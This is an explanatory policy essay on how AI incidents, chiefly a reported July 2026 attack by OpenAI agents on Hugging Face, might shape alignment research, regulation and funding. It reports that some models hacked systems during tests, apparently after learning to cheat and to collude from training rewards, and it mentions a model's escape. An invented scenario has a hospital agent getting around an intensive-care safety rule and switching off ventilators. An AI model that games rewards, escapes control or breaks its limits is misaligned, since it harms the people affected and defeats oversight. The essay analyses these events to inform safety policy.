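| Federal incident reporting | Missed warnings | Undecided | Supply data, if researchers can see it |
| EU investigations | Weak sandboxes and poor testing | Disputed | Leave it alone |
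| Manchester Compact | Missed warnings and lack of outside checks | Undecided | Leave it alone |
| Amodei's proposals | Weak oversight, and possibly training that rewards cheating | Yes | Give it more time by slowing other work |

None of these measures sets aside money for alignment research. CNAS wants Congress to increase the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main technical office for advanced AI. The center's current budget is about $10 million a year. Independent proposals range from $59 million to $100 million, and Britain's equivalent institute runs on about $88 million. Much of the extra money would probably pay for testing models, and testing can reveal misbehaviour without showing how to prevent it.

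CNAS also makes two cheaper suggestions. The government could assure companies that working together on alignment would not break competition law, and it could extend an existing law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI misbehaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, so they have useful evidence to compare. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear utilities gained a good deal from sharing fault reports.

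The proposal from Covino and colleagues comes closest to requiring the research. They suggest making companies present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before using the system where the stakes are high. As a backup, the government could set a minimum amount of computing for defensive research. Under the accounting identity, a minimum share would make safety research grow with the company. It would be difficult to decide what counts as defensive research. OpenAI already spends a good deal of computing on monitoring, and a company could call that research without learning anything new about alignment.

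Some measures could also slow alignment research. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend internal use of a model, including by the people studying what was wrong with it. The bill lets the commerce secretary limit an order to particular uses, so officials could exempt safety work, but they wouldn't have to. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a company to preserve the model's weights and records after an emergency order, which would help anyone who later got permission to study them.

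Restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, might do more damage. Many academics and small groups can examine a model's internal workings only if they can download it, so a broad restriction would concentrate alignment research inside the companies that build the models. Hugging Face, whose chief executive wants more open models without restrictions, used one from the Chinese company Z.ai to analyse the attack. But Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune that governments were more likely to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities.

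The largest gap between the measures and the failure is in training. OpenAI thinks its models learned to cheat and to work together from the rewards it gave them, and only Amodei's power to block training comes close to addressing that cause. Nobody yet knows which training methods reliably prevent this behaviour. That gives lawmakers a good reason not to prescribe any, but it is also an argument for paying researchers to find out which ones work.

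## Would a more harmful AI incident strengthen alignment research or stall it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. Similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage, as Booth points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). People who worry about AI have argued for years over what would follow an incident like that. Some expect it to strengthen alignment research, and some expect it to stall the work. Others think it would lead researchers to work on the wrong problem, or change very little. Most of these arguments predate the July incident, so it offers a partial test of them.

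### A risk that people can no longer dismiss

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, argued that a real disaster would give the public an industry to blame. People see a pandemic as a natural event, so they have only dull institutional failures to be angry about. The accident at Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet by lc's account it led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. If people could blame one large AI company for millions of deaths, lc argued, the government would impose heavy costs, probably clumsily, on anyone building something similar. The post compares this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to a war in the wrong country but also to a new security department and bigger intelligence budgets.

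Three Mile Island is a weaker example than it looks, because orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident. The argument is also mainly about slowing AI research. For new rules to increase alignment research as well, they would have to make companies show how their models behave before selling them. The post imagines a regulator like the FDA, which requires roughly that of drug companies.

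Events have supported the claim about blame. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all its data on the incident. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in Sam Altman for a briefing the same day, but Congress has still not passed a law.

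The incident also exposed other failures. What happened at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found three similar cases. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) adds that Google confirmed, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Researchers might never have heard of these cases otherwise. Similarly, NIH collected hundreds of overdue reports after Gelsinger's death.

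Stricter rules would help alignment research most if a remedy were within reach. CT manufacturers already had a way to reduce radiation doses when the scandal over them broke. No one has a comparable method for alignment, so a law could require companies to look for one but not to install it.

### Careful companies stop and others continue

The second expectation is that the same public anger would have the opposite effect. Someone replying to lc predicts that a disaster would shut down the most advanced projects, and that others would later replace them in other countries or in secret. Very powerful AI would arrive later but would be less likely to be aligned.

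Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* applies similar reasoning to a company that stops while its competitors continue. It estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would move to competitors. If the most careful company stopped, it would also lose its influence over policy, and others would cite it as a warning against listening to people who worry about AI.

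Researchers' attitudes might change too. Another reply to lc argues that once a law covers a subject, people stop treating it as a moral question, so most AI researchers would see alignment as paperwork. Some would also blame safety advocates for the new rules.

Astral Codex Ten gives no calculation for its 10%, but history broadly supports the idea behind it. Waymo kept growing after General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi service, and Boeing and Douglas took the market that De Havilland had opened with the Comet. But De Havilland's rivals also gained the safety knowledge from the Comet. A shutdown would therefore harm alignment research mainly if the remaining companies were less careful or could not see what the closed company had learned.

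So far the July incident has not shut down any AI lab. OpenAI paused some training, released Astra in September, and then delayed Astra's successor because its own researchers had concerns. Researchers also show little sign of turning against safety advocates. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Astral Codex Ten. However, no new law has yet burdened these researchers, and the expected backlash is against regulation more than against warnings about AI.

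Companies have begun to organise against restrictions. Less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for cyber defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it mostly a lobbying effort, which presents open models as safety tools while governments consider limiting them. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). If one country passed a strict law after a fatal incident, this objection would be harder to answer unless other countries passed similar laws.

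### Research on the wrong problem

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to switch it off. It says any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and they would draw lessons about weaker systems.

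Its example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies might respond that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. A reply to lc warns that Congress would award grants by criteria that made sense to Congress, and that its rules might accidentally ban the approaches most likely to work.

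There is more evidence for this expectation than for the second. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and concluded only later that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out structured testing, and most of the British funding announced in October is for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

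Public pressure would probably push the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an attack that no person ordered. The majority may be right about which danger is greater, but legislators who followed its opinion would spend more on preventing misuse than on alignment.

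Alignment researchers can misread an incident too. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI had given some of the July models no alignment training at all, in which case the attack would not be evidence that such training fails. Astral Codex Ten rightly treats this as a guess. But Shlegeris also warned that people who claimed too much would look foolish when more evidence came out, and that warning would matter even more after a fatal incident, when reporters would want an explanation the same day.

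Misdirected research can be corrected, as happened with the Comet. OpenAI revised its account by late August, about five weeks after its disclosure, because it had kept investigating and still had most of the records. The risk of lasting misdirection is greatest when officials settle the law or the budget before investigators finish.

### Reading the event through old beliefs

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) draws on governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021 Soares, who now leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advised people concerned about AI to treat pandemic policy as practice. The test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares estimated that only a handful of researchers wanted this work and that no industry depended on it. Yet governments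 did not agree to ban the research, even after a pandemic had killed millions of people. Soares expected them to do worse on AI, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

*If Anyone Builds It* repeated the comparison in August 2025. It argued that even a remote chance that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, which experts could not rule out, should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. It also suggested that the pandemic may have made reform harder because the subject became a political quarrel.

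*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, explains why this might happen. People experience an event as a warning only if their existing view of the world gives it that meaning. Otherwise, they are more likely to be confused, blame something else or get used to the harm. A reply to the post quotes the essayist Gwern, who wrote in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, someone who isn't worried can call the same event a minor, easily patched bug.

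Readers of Soares's post objected that one case proves little. They pointed out that governments had worked seriously on fixing the Y2K computer bug, securing Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and tracking asteroids. One reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found officials easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

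The pandemic example has also weakened a little with time. According to a note on the book's website, by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. A five-year delay is a poor response to a pandemic, but it is still a response. lc's point about blame explains much of the difference between the cases, because nobody ever settled where the virus came from.

Surveys since July mostly support Soares. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had risen over the previous year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In late September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed. In October, 64% of adults told a different pollster that AI was developing too fast, but Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened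 by artificial intelligence* had already found that 6 in 10 voters thought its use was moving too quickly. The questions differ, but neither comparison suggests that the incident changed many minds.

Commentators also saw what they expected to see. Platformer's Casey Newton received replies that called the attack a marketing stunt, or harmless because the models had no intentions of their own. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, which has long warned about misalignment, called it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers did not intend. The evidence favours the post's reading, but few people seem to have changed their minds.

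Some people in important jobs did react strongly. Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". If a few dozen executives and officials take a risk more seriously, that may affect alignment research more than a small shift in the polls would.

A more harmful incident does not necessarily get more attention. Digital Spirits gives the example of an attack on Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, in which someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. This did far more damage than July's attack on Hugging Face but received much less attention. Digital Spirits suggests that people noticed the Hugging Face attack partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. The Mexico attack may also have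 received less attention because a human was directing the AI, which made it look like ordinary crime.

### Predictions that people can now check

Several of the older posts made claims definite enough to compare with events.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| lc, 2022: a company to blame would bring severe regulation | Officials acted against OpenAI within two weeks, but Congress has passed no law. The prediction was about mass deaths, so July tests it only weakly. |
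| A market cited in a reply to Soares, 2022: 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 | Probably too low, given who signed the July letter |
| Gwern, 2023: there will be no warning shots, because people will not agree that an event is one | Half right. OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot, but others dismissed it. |
| If Anyone Builds It, August 2025: when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news" | Right about Anthropic's Mythos, whose escape in April drew little attention, and wrong about July |
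| If Anyone Builds It, August 2025: companies retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong | Partly right. OpenAI published likely causes, but nobody could experiment on the main model. |

The 7% forecast is the most interesting because it came from a market rather than a single author, though the market's result would still depend on the exact wording of its question. Many of the letter's signers had worried about AI for years, and the events of July may have changed what they were willing to say in public more than what they believed.

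### How AI differs from gene therapy

Companies could abandon gene therapy after 1999 without disappointing many customers, because it had no established product. AI already has many users. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. AI also has so many uses that most would keep earning money after a disaster in one of them. A funding collapse like the one people remember from gene therapy therefore looks unlikely.

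But customers who keep paying for AI are not necessarily paying for alignment. Hospitals bought safer scanners because they could compare their radiation doses. A business can't easily compare how two models would behave when a task turns out to be impossible. AI companies have large revenues, but some also have large losses and depend on investors. In gene therapy, listed companies retreated furthest, and Anthropic has just become a listed company.

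A more worrying difference is that much alignment research takes place inside the companies that would be blamed for a disaster. Universities and the NIH, which did not answer to the shareholders of Wilson's company, kept gene therapy research going through its bad years. The lawyers defending an AI company in court would also advise it on what its researchers could publish, and an angry government might suspend the models those researchers study.

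Outside researchers can't easily take over the research, because some of the most important questions concern the strongest models. Wilson's laboratory could share its new viruses widely, but no company would do the same with a model that had just caused a death, and there are good reasons not to.

AI also changes faster than gene therapy did. Scientists spent more than a decade redesigning the retrovirus that caused leukaemias, and the result was still useful when they finished. OpenAI released Astra six weeks after disclosing the July incident. If researchers needed two years to correct a particular fault, companies might have already retired every model that had it. Knowledge about training should last longer than a patch for one model. If rewarding models for cheating leads them to break into other systems, that lesson could apply to many later models.

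If Anyone Builds It makes a stronger version of this point using the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. The site argues that AI developers are more like alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. This comparison is too pessimistic about July, since OpenAI did find a plausible cause in its training records. Understanding every component is also not always enough, as De Havilland found with the Comet.

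### Fifty deaths with two explanations

In an invented case, 50 patients in several hospitals die in one night after an AI agent that manages the hospitals' equipment turns off their ventilators. The case has two versions, which differ only in the evidence about the cause.

In the clear version, the agent's records survive. Managers had told it to keep electricity use below a limit, and it got around the rule that protected intensive care, which nobody had asked it to do. Independent engineers get access to the model and reproduce the failure in a simulated hospital within a month.

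In the disputed version, some records are missing. The hospitals had installed a faulty software update that week, and criminals had also broken into their network. A year later, experts still disagree about the cause. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a similar situation, in which each hospital first blames something different and much of the public loses interest before anyone finds the cause.

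Money would probably move towards alignment in the clear version. Hospitals would want proof that an agent respects its limits, and foundations would have a specific problem to fund. The developer's own budget might shrink as customers left and families sued. In the disputed version, the money would go to network security, backup power and software testing. These would all protect patients, but alignment researchers would have to argue for a share.

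The clear version could do the most damage through new rules. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide work on alignment, 250 of them at the developer, and an emergency order stops those 250 from running experiments for six months. The field would lose 250 × 0.5 = 125 person-years of work, an eighth of its annual total. New grants could pay for another 125 people elsewhere, but they would need training and access to a comparable model. The disputed version would be less likely to bring such an order, or any law about how models behave.

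A clear case would probably also draw students and engineers into the field and drive some staff out of the company. Those who stayed might say little to outsiders during the lawsuits. In a disputed case, newcomers would have less reason to choose the subject, and researchers who had blamed misalignment on the first day could lose credibility if the criminals turned out to be responsible.

After the clear case, many researchers would study why the agent treated a safety rule as an obstacle, which is close to the centre of alignment, but they might also spend too long on hospitals. The disputed case could encourage work on keeping tamper-proof records of an agent's actions and on telling a misaligned agent from a hijacked one. That work has been slow to attract funding, and it would be useful after every later incident.

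The clear case seems more likely to strengthen alignment research, provided researchers keep their access to the model. The disputed case resembles COVID-19, and Soares's pessimism fits it much better. A higher death toll would make both cases more serious, but it wouldn't make the disputed one easier to explain.

### Plans made before an incident

All four expectations give a reason to prepare. *If Anyone Builds It* supports preparing with the example of the Iraq war. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 2001 attacks, and they used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. After a shock, people who already have a plan can change government policy a great deal, even if the plan doesn't address what happened.

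When AI employees asked in July for tools to pace development, part of the design work already existed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had sorted possible responses to superintelligence into several plans, Astral Codex Ten explains. In one, the leading company uses its lead of one to six months for last-minute alignment research. In another, the leading countries agree to slow down together and check that the others are complying.

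A ready-made plan can also cause the misdirection that the third expectation predicts, as the early draft of the Kill Switch Act shows. It is safer to prepare for the investigation than to settle on a remedy, because an investigation is useful whatever the cause turns out to be. The earlier cases suggest some specific steps:

1. Companies could keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, and preserve the weights of any model involved in a serious incident.
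2. Governments could name an independent investigator in advance, with a legal right to see training data and run the model under secure conditions.
3. Laws that allow officials to suspend a model could exempt the people studying its failure.
4. Funders could promise money for several years, so that research continues after public attention fades.
5. Researchers who disagree about AI risk could write down what evidence would change their minds, before anyone has a reputation or a lawsuit to protect.

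*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to planning around disasters because hoping for one is callous, and because people tend to treat a detailed scenario as a forecast and so may not recognise a danger that looks different. It favours teaching the public a general view of the risk instead. But none of the five steps depends on a particular scenario, and most would be worth taking even if no fatal incident ever occurred. Independent access will be the hardest to arrange, because companies would have to agree to it, or legislators impose it, while the models still seem to be under control.
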